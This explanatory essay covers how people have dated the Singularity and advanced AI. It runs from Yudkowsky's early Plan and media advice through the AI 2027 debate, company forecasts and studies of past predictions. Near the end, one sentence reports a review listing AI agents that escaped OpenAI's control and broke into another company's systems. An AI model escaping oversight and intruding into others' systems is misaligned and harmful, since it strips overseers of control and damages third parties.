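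Yudkowsky later asked readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose opinions he did not share. That covers the Plan, the 2008 scenario and the exchange about looking foolish. It does not cover the range he gave in January 2002, but he discarded that in 2003 along with the rest of his earlier futurism.

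Writing to the SL4 list in May 2006, Yudkowsky was scathing about popular futurism as a whole, but he called Kurzweil serious and honest. He distinguished Kurzweil, who made a detailed attempt to support his claims, from the people who supply newspapers with quotations. He blamed the field, where everyone was self-trained and no standard reading list covered the psychology of judgement. In one experiment he described, business students seemed to value insurance against a specific danger more than insurance against a general one that included it. The students, who were about to travel to Bangkok, offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, including that flight.

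The same effect could make a Singularity at 2 p.m. on a particular Tuesday seem more convincing than one at some time in the century. It also applies to the Plan, which describes fourteen stages of technology, from a new programming language to the final "Transcendence". If every stage were necessary and each had a 90% chance of being ready on time once the earlier ones were, the chance of finishing on time would be only about 23%. The real figure might be higher, because Yudkowsky thought that some stages could be skipped. Engineers need this sort of detail to know what to build next, but each added detail makes it less probable that events will follow the plan, and the Plan gave readers both the instructions and the date.

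## Rules proposed for speaking to the public

Yudkowsky also used the Plan to advise readers on how to talk about the Singularity. In a section headed "Memetics strategy", he tried to work out how the idea could reach people who might help without alarming everyone else. (A meme is an idea that spreads from person to person.) In *Memetics*, Yudkowsky (2000) condensed the section into "The Ten Suggestions of Transhumanist Memetics", which he posted on 2 January, the day after he announced the Plan. None of the passages discussed below forbids naming a date, but several affect where and how a date could appear.

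Lias feared for the group's credibility, but Yudkowsky, writing nine months earlier, worried more that outsiders would believe what they heard and try to stop the Singularity. He thought the easiest path to it required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians and no television fad. He wanted to put off any campaign aimed at the general public until it became necessary, and thought that "maybe" the work should be finished before the Singularity became a public issue, if that was possible. He doubted the quiet would last, because he expected someone else to spread the idea if Singularitarians did not. For the same reason, he called the ethical question of leaving ordinary people out "somewhat moot".

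A near date makes that sort of quiet harder to keep. People can ignore the news that machines may one day surpass them, but hearing that a group aims to build such a machine by 2010 gives them a reason to complain to a politician this year. Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion in his advice, though it follows fairly directly from what he wanted.

### Three steps of documents

Yudkowsky divided writing about the Singularity according to how readers would come across it. "First-step documents" were magazine and newspaper articles, television interviews and any web page that outsiders' sites linked to. Most of their audience would never have heard of the Singularity. "Second-step documents" were the websites those articles referred to, and their readers had been interested, horrified or amused enough to type in an address. The third step was everything else on the web, for committed Singularitarians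 and people who had kept following links. He put *Staring Into the Singularity* in the second step and the Plan in the third, though he admitted he had not yet rewritten his sites to fit the scheme.

The scheme was meant to answer an objection about honesty. He said that serious journalists consider it a form of lying to present only part of an idea to make a better impression. He thought this would have been hard to dispute in 1990, but that the web had changed matters because a printed article could now include an address where readers would find the rest.

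That answer works only for readers who look up the address. Yudkowsky expected some people to stop partway through an article and others to finish it and look no further. He estimated it took at least a thousand actual readers to produce one person who would help, or perhaps a hundred if the readers were already used to such ideas. These figures don't measure how many people followed a link, but they suggest he expected to keep only a small share of his audience. Everyone else would read at most the introductory article, so any date in it had to make sense by itself.

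One of his rules does limit target dates. He wrote that even the existence of a Singularitarian group belonged in second-step or third-step documents. Announcing a group's target of 2010 reveals that the group exists, so under this rule the target had to stay out of introductory articles. The rule does not affect a forecast like Vinge's, which implies no organisation or plan.

### Future shock

Yudkowsky also wanted writers to limit "future shock", the disorientation people feel from too much change at once. His scale ran from level 0 (everyday technology) to level 4 (superhuman intelligence). A person's level was set by the most advanced technology they were comfortable with, even if they had heard of much more advanced ones. The notice *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, from the Foresight Institute, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance", and suggested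 that they had chosen correctly if the levels below seemed boring and those above flaky.

The general rule was to avoid taking readers up more than two levels at a time. An introductory article for people at level 1 or 2 should mention nanotechnology and AI but not "Powers", Yudkowsky's word for minds vastly more intelligent than humans. It could say that nobody can know what a greater intelligence would do, but should leave out the feedback loop in which each smarter mind builds an even smarter one. Yudkowsky conceded that a writer could say little about the Singularity to anyone below level 3, and that reaching the general public might require a jump of three levels.

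The scale ranks technologies, not years, but the rule about feedback still matters for dates. A reader who is told that the Singularity will come "between 2005 and 2020", but not about the feedback that would make it sudden, will probably take this as a date for clever computers, the same mistake people made with Bostrom's hardware dates. An article that follows the rule is therefore a poor place to give a date, because it cannot properly describe the event being dated.

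Yudkowsky suggested that writers could convey speed by asking what happens, if computers double in speed every two years, when AIs are doing the research. The question implies acceleration without naming a year. It also includes the feedback he had just advised leaving out, but he offered it as a quick dose of future shock for writers without room to introduce the idea gradually.

*Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a LessWrong post, argues that shock levels exist only because people picture a single future, and that they would disappear if people spread their probability over many possible futures. The post makes an exception for level 4, because that level concerns one powerful technology, while the others concern the sum of many. If this is right, the scale suits an audience that pictures a single future, which is also the audience most likely to remember a range of years as one year.

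### Truth and caveats

Yudkowsky wrote the Ten Suggestions in mock-biblical English, and most of them are about tone. For example, he told writers to keep their sense of humour, to give the audience enough future shock to feel but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night", and to offer knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor before immortality and wealth. The last three suggestions matter most for date-setting. Writers should include web references, because they cannot cover the subject in 2,500 words. They should put "endless caveats" on the web pages, not in the article. And whatever they say must be true and stay true "under the impact of the whole story".

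A range is part of the forecast itself, although the ninth suggestion, the one about caveats, could be read as permission to print a year and leave the uncertainty for the website. Lack of space is no reason to omit the range, since "probably between 2005 and 2020" is only five words. Elsewhere in the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", to explain why he had given each of his cost estimates as a minimum, a best guess and a maximum. In the same format, his forecast of October 2001 would be roughly 2005/2009/2020.

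The forecast's conditions, such as the absence of nuclear war, are caveats, so under the ninth suggestion they would go on the website. People who read only the article would not know that the last year depended on his own project.

Yudkowsky explained the tenth suggestion more fully in the Plan as "invariance under the whole story". A writer may leave things out, but a reader who goes on to read everything should not feel that the introduction was a lie. The scale of the story may change as long as its benefits, risks, hopes and fears stay the same. Writers must also believe every statement they make and use only emotions they would accept as a personal guide. Yudkowsky's example was an article that presents the Singularity as a few enhanced humans helping the world with scientific discoveries. If its author really expects superintelligences to rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule,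 the article fails both requirements. He advised such an author to stay vague and let readers imagine whatever they could accept. Readers who later learned the rest would then think they had pictured it badly instead of feeling deceived.

A writer whose real forecast is a range fails this test by printing a single year, because the full account contradicts it. Lias's wording, that the event might well come within people's lifetimes, passes easily. Yudkowsky's reasoning about vagueness would also allow a writer who expects the Singularity in about ten years to say nothing about when, and let readers assume that it is a century away. But he also required the hopes and fears to stay the same, and people do not fear a danger ten years off as they fear one that their great-grandchildren may face. His test therefore gives a writer who believes in a near date some reason to say at least that it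 is near.

The test is also about honesty rather than accuracy. In the Plan, Yudkowsky asked only that writers believe their statements. When he wrote that what people say "shall be true", he could hardly have meant that a forecast must come true, since nobody can check that in advance. A sincere forecaster who is badly wrong therefore breaks none of these rules. The rules also don't address what Lias feared most, the effect on an audience when an honestly given date passes.

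### Prophecy and authority

Lias had compared failed Singularity dates with failed predictions of the Rapture. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, had already tried to separate the subject from religion. Under the heading "Ultratechnology", he defined the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He first wrote that people could believe it was the Apocalypse of their religion if they kept quiet about it. He then decided that a "gag order" might be too strong and asked them at least to use separate words for the two. He distinguished technology from magic by whether someone presses a button or chants a spell.

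This principle rules out some grounds for a date, such as a calculation from scripture, but not hardware trends. It also affects how to state a date. Yudkowsky said that something fated to happen regardless of what people do is "destiny", whereas a natural event happens because people make it happen. A forecast that depends on funding, war and whether anyone does the work is therefore much closer to what he asked for than a year announced as inevitable, and his own dates usually had such conditions.

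He expected the principle to matter more if Singularitarians went public, because they would then attract "a lot of loonies". But his own language probably reinforced the suspicions of outsiders who already thought the movement might be a religion. He called the final stage of the Plan "Transcendence" and the best possible outcome "Apotheosis", and jokingly modelled his media advice on the Ten Commandments.

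Yudkowsky claimed no power to enforce any of this. In the preface to the Principles, he wrote that they were not articles of faith, that people could challenge or renounce most of them and still be Singularitarians, and that he had no particular authority to define them. He was stricter about two principles, calling anyone who broke the rule on religion a "poser" and maintaining that a true Singularitarian must want the Singularity for everyone. He said writers could ignore the media advice "as circumstances warrant", and he proposed to "wing it" when he set out a timetable for publicity. Even if he had included a rule on dates, members could have ignored it without penalty.

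Yudkowsky also wrote a short guide called "Singularity Writing Advice", apparently for the Singularity Institute. It used to be on a wiki named Accelerating Future, but no archived copy has turned up, so it is unknown whether the guide had a rule on dates.

### A range loses its last year

Yudkowsky's warning about quotation is the most useful of this advice for dates. He told writers that a reporter might lift any sentence out of context, which he had learned the hard way from a friendly author. Concluding paragraphs were especially at risk. Readers would not remember a whole argument when they repeated it to friends, so an introductory article had to be harmless even if only its highlights survived, in the wrong order. But he did not want writers to censor themselves, and told them to "go ahead and say it" if they needed to say something quotable.

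His 2001 forecast shows how a range can get shortened. The first three rows below follow his scheme, and the last two are invented examples of how people commonly shorten the result.

| Where it appears | What it says | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced page | A curve that peaks at 2008 to 2010, with less than 5% left over at each end, and the conditions | Nothing |
| Linked website | Probably between 2005 and 2020, most likely 2008 to 2010, and the conditions | The curve |
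| Introductory article | Probably between 2005 and 2020 | The likeliest years and the conditions |
| Reporter's quotation | As early as 2005 | "Probably" and the last year |
| Headline or list | 2005 | Everything except the first year |

The headline can mislead without anyone in this chain lying. The reporter's version is still true, since Yudkowsky did think the Singularity might come in 2005. That year is also the nearest and most exciting one, and it comes first in the sentence. But he gave it less than a 5% chance of coming that early, so the headline presents as his prediction something he considered very unlikely.

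The later compilation that listed him under 2005 reduced his range in this way. Boys Who Cried AI, in its entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, quotes the same range, with 2008 or 2010 as the most likely years, and then lists 2010 as the predicted arrival. That is much fairer than 2005, but it still treats the prediction as nine years ahead, when the range extended to nineteen. Both lists had room for only one year per person, so neither could record the full range. Two cases cannot show how often journalists do the same.

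A writer who heeds the warning can choose wording that does less harm when shortened. "Probably by 2020" contains only one year to quote. If a reporter drops "probably", the claim becomes too confident, but on Yudkowsky's curve it was still about 95% likely. The wording omits the earliest year, which mattered to anyone planning for the worst. It would have spared Yudkowsky the failures that people recorded against him for 2005 and 2010, but not the miss in 2020.

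## Who names dates and who declines in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. The group was led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), and it put the year in the title, where headlines would copy it. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027, then takes over AI research, and reaches superintelligence before the end of the year. *AI 2027* calls this an intelligence explosion, essentially the runaway process that Vinge took from Good.

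### What the year meant

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, later explained why the scenario was so specific. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through one possibility in detail is valuable even if that possibility is unlikely. He therefore accepted Yudkowsky's 2006 point about added details, but thought the details were worth including.

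One benefit of a detailed story is that people can check it against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the change from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The year in *AI 2027* came from Kokotajlo. When the group started drafting in January 2024, 2027 was his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually every task. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, but the group still thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year. One co-author later wrote that pushing for a date between Kokotajlo's and their own would probably have been reasonable. This co-author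 had found 2027 plausible enough and had given some weight to the argument that people needed to hear how soon things could become extreme.

A forecaster's most likely year can come well before the median. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, gives 2031 as the arrival of AGI in his most likely scenario and 2034 as his median. The two differ because AGI could come very late but cannot come earlier than today, so the distribution has a long tail of later dates. A title that names the most likely year may therefore name a year by which the forecaster thinks the event will probably not have happened.

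Newspapers missed this distinction. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post, the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror all implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The Washington Post compared the year previously given as most likely with Kokotajlo's new median, which by then was the end of 2030. His earlier median was 2028, so the real delay was about two and a half years, and the comparison made it look about a year longer. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

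### How the medians moved

The delay that the newspapers reported was small compared with the earlier changes in both men's forecasts.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
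| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest figures are rough. Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machines by 2040, which Lifland later converted into a median of about 2070. Lifland's own older forecasts gave late dates partly because he assumed that people who work on AI safety lean towards early ones. He moved his date from 2060 to 2050 after AI did much better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than he and other forecasters had expected. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median became 29 years earlier.

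In 2026 the forecasts reversed direction again and moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier. They felt somewhat more confident in these dates because they had improved their methods.

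That confidence lasted less than three months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

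Kokotajlo and his co-authors responded by moving their dates much earlier. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. By 10 November all the co-authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development by much. Their estimates of the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so at least one of them thought it less likely than not.

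These dates are for three separate events, and comparing them carelessly can hide how much a forecast has changed. In April, Kokotajlo gave "mid-2028" for an AI that replaces programmers. In November, he gave "2027" for one that replaces researchers, which is harder to build, so the change was larger than the difference between the two years suggests. Because a single report moved the forecasts so far, the November dates will probably move again, in either direction.

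Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted most of METR's findings but objected to inferring from them that superintelligence would come sooner. METR had studied the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence late usually doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. Tadepalli pointed out that METR's report has no bearing on that step, so it gave good reason to bring the date forward only to people who already believed the step was short.

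### The argument over the title

Yudkowsky, who had once had "Singularity 2005" printed on T-shirts, thought the title was a mistake. In the comments under his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he accused the group of "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought they had gained in the short term at the expense of people who cooperated better, and said he hadn't complained earlier because he expected complaining to have no effect. Lias had made the same argument about credibility in October 2000.

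Kokotajlo replied that the group had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. He also reported how the authors had voted on the title. His own first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", named after "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast he wrote in 2021 and published without its ending. His third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", was the only option he now considered better than the one they used, though it came with a web address that contained the year.

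Other people defended the title. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that anyone who believes in such a near date should say so loudly, so that the public can treat the problem as urgent and the forecaster can stand corrected if nothing happens. Another commenter thought the exact year hardly mattered, because nobody would object to the title if AI was obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would have drawn criticism too if it wasn't. Lifland added that the website had clearly described 2027 as a plausible year, roughly the most likely one, and not as a confident prediction.

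Lifland was right about the website, but the newspaper errors show that many people saw the year without the explanation. Yudkowsky had warned writers about this problem in 2000. Habryka's defence also fits Kokotajlo better than Lifland, whose median was four years later than the title. Nobody can judge before the end of 2027 whether the title will destroy the group's credibility.

The November update put the year back in a headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "Looks like" is a hedge, but the headline omits the condition that nobody slows development down. The authors want AI companies to pause or slow down, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. If people follow their advice, the superhuman researcher will not arrive in 2027, and a reader who knows only the headline may count that as a failed prediction.

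### What the companies announced

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on a task by themselves for days or weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls such a system a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic was also trying to build the technology it forecast, as Yudkowsky was in 2001.

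*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, asks what probability Anthropic meant. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but some of Amodei's other statements sounded weaker. Vinge's "surprised" had also left the probability unstated. The post says the prediction will probably be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. It says that by early 2027 AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies, and will probably succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full workday.

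METR's estimate suggests that this was too cautious about AI research. Lifland and colleagues explain that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. But Anthropic's own claim was even stronger, since it covered most fields and not just AI research. Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its research and development AI now does. Lifland and colleagues extended that trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, some months after Anthropic's forecast for a system with broader abilities. The projected date may well be too late, because it doesn't account for any further speed-up from automation.

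Early 2027 is only weeks away, but outsiders may not be able to judge the forecast until later. Redwood Research noted that a company may keep its most powerful systems to itself for a while, and that automation outside software is harder to measure. Vinge and Yudkowsky did not have this problem because they described an event that nobody could have missed.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals, but he was announcing them because the public ought to know about plans with such large consequences. Yudkowsky had published his target for 2010 mainly to find money and staff, whereas Altman's reason would apply even to a company that had plenty of both.

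OpenAI's target of March 2028, like Yudkowsky's 2010, need not be a median date, and a company can also choose an easy target. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before OpenAI's target for what sounds like a similar system, though OpenAI's standard may be lower. OpenAI's target of an "intern" for September 2026 has already come due. Two fair judges could disagree about whether the company met it, because "intern" could mean a helpful assistant or a junior colleague who runs experiments alone.

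Many forecasters had discounted what AI companies said about their own progress, perhaps because those companies have something to sell. In his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) complained that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, and asked whether they had really needed three METR staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace.

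### Probabilities in place of a date

Several prominent people give the probability of the event within some period instead of naming a year. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slowed development and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Given his uncertainty, he considered a plan bad if it assumed superintelligence would arrive after 2027 or had no fallback for a later arrival.

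Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel summarized him as seeing a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, as quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By that estimate, such a system probably won't appear within the year, but Christiano still wants companies to pause. Kokotajlo's group gives a higher probability and also recommends a pause, so the case for urgency doesn't depend on the chance being above one half.

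In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could improve itself enormously with a fixed supply of computers. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years and put his median date for full automation at 2040. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be completely automated in 2027, but said this might happen in 2028 or 2029. Both agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that society needed a plan either way.

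Even in that conversation, Patel left out the condition on Kokotajlo's forecast. He introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believed that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying he didn't think everybody would probably be dead in a couple of years, but that people would probably lose control of AI unless the companies slowed down substantially. A reporter working from a headline is likely to do worse than Patel, who knows the subject well and had his guest in front of him. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says that he himself expects superintelligence by 2030, but he states no probability.

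The fullest distribution is on Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander gives AGI, defined as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He forecasts later events relative to AGI, giving a 50% chance, for example, that AI will clearly surpass the greatest human experts in most fields within four years of it. He wrote this before METR's report. He sided with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly for what he called the "cowardly" reason that a less dramatic forecast is usually safer.

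A distribution like this also shows why a median can move without any new discovery. Suppose that 2027 ends without AGI and Alexander learns nothing else. He drops the 25% he had assigned to the years up to 2027, and his new median is the point that divides the remaining 75% in half. That point lies halfway through the quarter he gave to the years between 2034 and 2045, so if he spreads that quarter evenly, his median moves from 2034 to about 2039, even though he has kept the same view. Part of any delay in a forecaster's dates may come from time passing.

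### Those who decline

Yudkowsky now declines to name a date. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its title states a condition, whereas the title of *AI 2027* gives a year. They argue that some questions about the future are much easier than others. People who understood the physics could foresee heavier-than-air flight and nuclear weapons, but were far worse at predicting when someone would build them. Yudkowsky and Soares think superhuman AI is similar. They are confident about what would happen if someone built it with present methods, but treat the timing as a hard question that they do not need to answer.

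Lias worried mainly about credibility, whereas the book argues that nobody knows enough to give a good date. Its warning also does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 can accept every step of the argument, though they may feel less urgency to act.

In the comments under his post of December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. He had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". He was mainly objecting to a late date, Ajeya Cotra's median estimate of around 2050 for when AI would transform society. Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had compared the computing power that AI needs with quantities from biology, including the size of the genome and all the computation in the history of evolution. Yudkowsky considered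 these comparisons absurd and believed such forecasts had come to control how money was spent. Lias had feared what would happen when an early date passed, but a date that is too late can do harm long before it arrives, because people put off work they think can wait.

When pressed, Yudkowsky told Cotra only that her timelines were too long and gave no date of his own. A commenter objected that he had revealed more than he admitted. Yudkowsky had a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that runs to 2030, and had suggested in a tweet that young children might not live to see kindergarten. He had also argued hard against dates around 2050 but rarely criticized very early ones. From this the commenter inferred a median of about 2028 to 2030, and thought that if dangerous AI came after 2037, Yudkowsky's hints would turn out worse than Cotra's explicit forecast.

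The objection is partly fair. Yudkowsky can reject a method without supplying a better one, and a bet and a tweet are poor evidence of anyone's median. But someone who treats people who believe in 2050 as fools must be fairly sure that date is wrong, and that is a forecast about timing. Because he never states it as a probability, nobody can score it, and he gives up the "test of fire" he welcomed in 2001.

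Soares has been more explicit, although he declines to name a year. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, and that he long ago stopped paying into his retirement account. His median for the end of humanity must therefore fall before late 2036. One of his colleagues at MIRI, a researcher writing in a personal capacity about *AI 2027*, went further and gave 2028 as the most likely year for humans to lose control of the Earth.

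A year after the book appeared, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published a review of it subtitled "One Year Closer". They listed what had changed since September 2025, including AI agents that automated hours of programming work and others that escaped OpenAI's control and broke into another company's systems. Such a review lets them update an undated warning by pointing to events. It also leaves them free to say "closer" every year, which was the weakness in Lias's proposal.

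The LessWrong writer Valentine (2025) had suggested a remedy for that weakness in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. Valentine compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops, and expected people to say in 2028 that AGI had taken a little longer than they thought but was now just around the corner. If the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in June 2025, Valentine proposed, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. This proposal sets a year for checking a belief without predicting when AI will arrive, so someone who refuses to forecast could still adopt it. The test is its weak point, because Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically the same" precisely.

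The statements in the rows below describe different events as well as different dates, so they do not form a single scale from early to late.

| Speaker | Event | Kind of statement | Date or probability | When given or revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | Scenario, set in roughly the likeliest year | End of 2027 | April 2025; note on uncertainty added by January 2026 |
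| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Probability | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | Probabilities from several authors | 35% to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Forecast, probability unclear | Late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 |
| OpenAI | Automated research intern; automated researcher | Targets | September 2026; March 2028 | October 2025 |
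| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Probability distribution | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | By June 2026 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Probability | One in three within a year | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Probability | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median | 2040 | November 2026 |
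| Patel | Superintelligence | Deadline without a probability | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Soares | End of humanity | Probability | Better than even within ten years | October 2026 |
| Yudkowsky | Superintelligence | Refusal | None | December 2025 |
| Valentine | Reconsidering the focus on doom | Date for a review | 2028 | June 2025 |

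## Whether the arrival of advanced AI can be dated

Yudkowsky refuses to name a year because he thinks nobody knows enough to pick one, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander think they know enough to state probabilities. One way to judge between them is to check how accurate earlier predictions were, and whether people who understood AI came closer than people who did not.

### A spreadsheet of old predictions

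Armstrong's advice to widen one's error bars came from a study, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The study used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 indicated when a machine would match human abilities.

To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong turned each one into a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If a forecaster had named a year by which AI was 50% likely, Armstrong used that year, and if a source reported the views of a group, he used the median expert's answer. When someone had dated only a superintelligence or a partial AI, he left the date unchanged. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, although Vinge gave that year no special weight. The method allows many predictions to be plotted on one graph, but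 it discards what the forecasters said about their own uncertainty.

Gaps of fifty years between the experts' predictions were common, and when two experts differ by that much, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AI arrives. In 34 of the 95 predictions, AI was between 16 and 25 years away at the time of writing. One popular explanation for this cluster is that forecasters prefer a date near enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to refute during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster weak evidence that experts favour such dates. They found no support for a rival theory that people expect AI just before their own deaths.

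Their best-known finding was that experts did no better than anyone else, although most of the predicted dates had not yet come, so they could compare only the patterns of the predictions, not their accuracy. The cluster held 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%), and the two graphs looked almost identical.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that even that comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public data had no column for who was an expert, but they did have one for predictions that relied on expert authority. That column had 62 entries, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. The finding may still be true, but these data do not show it.

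Armstrong and Sotala also compared the predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it gave an earlier date. The failed group therefore could not include anyone who had said in 1970 that AI was sixty years away.

Neither the wide disagreement nor the paper's theoretical argument depends on the faulty column. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the arrival of human-level AI does it a few times in a career and may never find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that forecasters could partly make up for this by breaking the problem into pieces and testing themselves on predictions that can be checked sooner.

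### One factor out of three

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued against dating the arrival of advanced AI in an imaginary conversation with Moravec, set in 1988, when Moravec published *Mind Children*. Moravec had projected from graphs of computing power that supercomputers would perform 10 trillion (10¹³) operations a second by about 2010. He had also estimated, by extrapolating from the retina, that the brain does about the same amount of computing. Yudkowsky's version of Moravec concludes that strong AI should arrive around 2010 and adds that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years.

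Yudkowsky put the hardware's arrival in 2008, but it came earlier. Blue Gene/L had reached more than 25 times Moravec's figure by October 2005. Human-level AI did not follow in 2010 or for many years afterwards.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that the date depends on three factors:

1. how much computing power is available at a given time, C(t);
2. how much people know at that time about intelligence and algorithms, K(t);
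3. how much computing power it takes to build an AI at each level of knowledge, R(K).

AI becomes possible at the first time t when C(t) ≥ R(K(t)), where C is the available computing power, K is people's knowledge about intelligence, and R is the computing power AI requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of C. He used the computing power of the brain as his estimate of R(K(t)), but the brain shows only how much computing evolution's design needs. People may need far more if they know little about intelligence, or far less if they know a great deal. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could extrapolate K well, that almost nobody knew anything about R, and that ignorance of either one was enough to invalidate the predicted date.

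He had made a similar mistake himself when he moved his forecast from 2025 to 2008, partly because he had lowered his estimate of the computing power an AI would need. In 2021 he still thought a well-designed AI could need much less computing power than a brain, but he no longer used this to predict when anyone would know how to build one.

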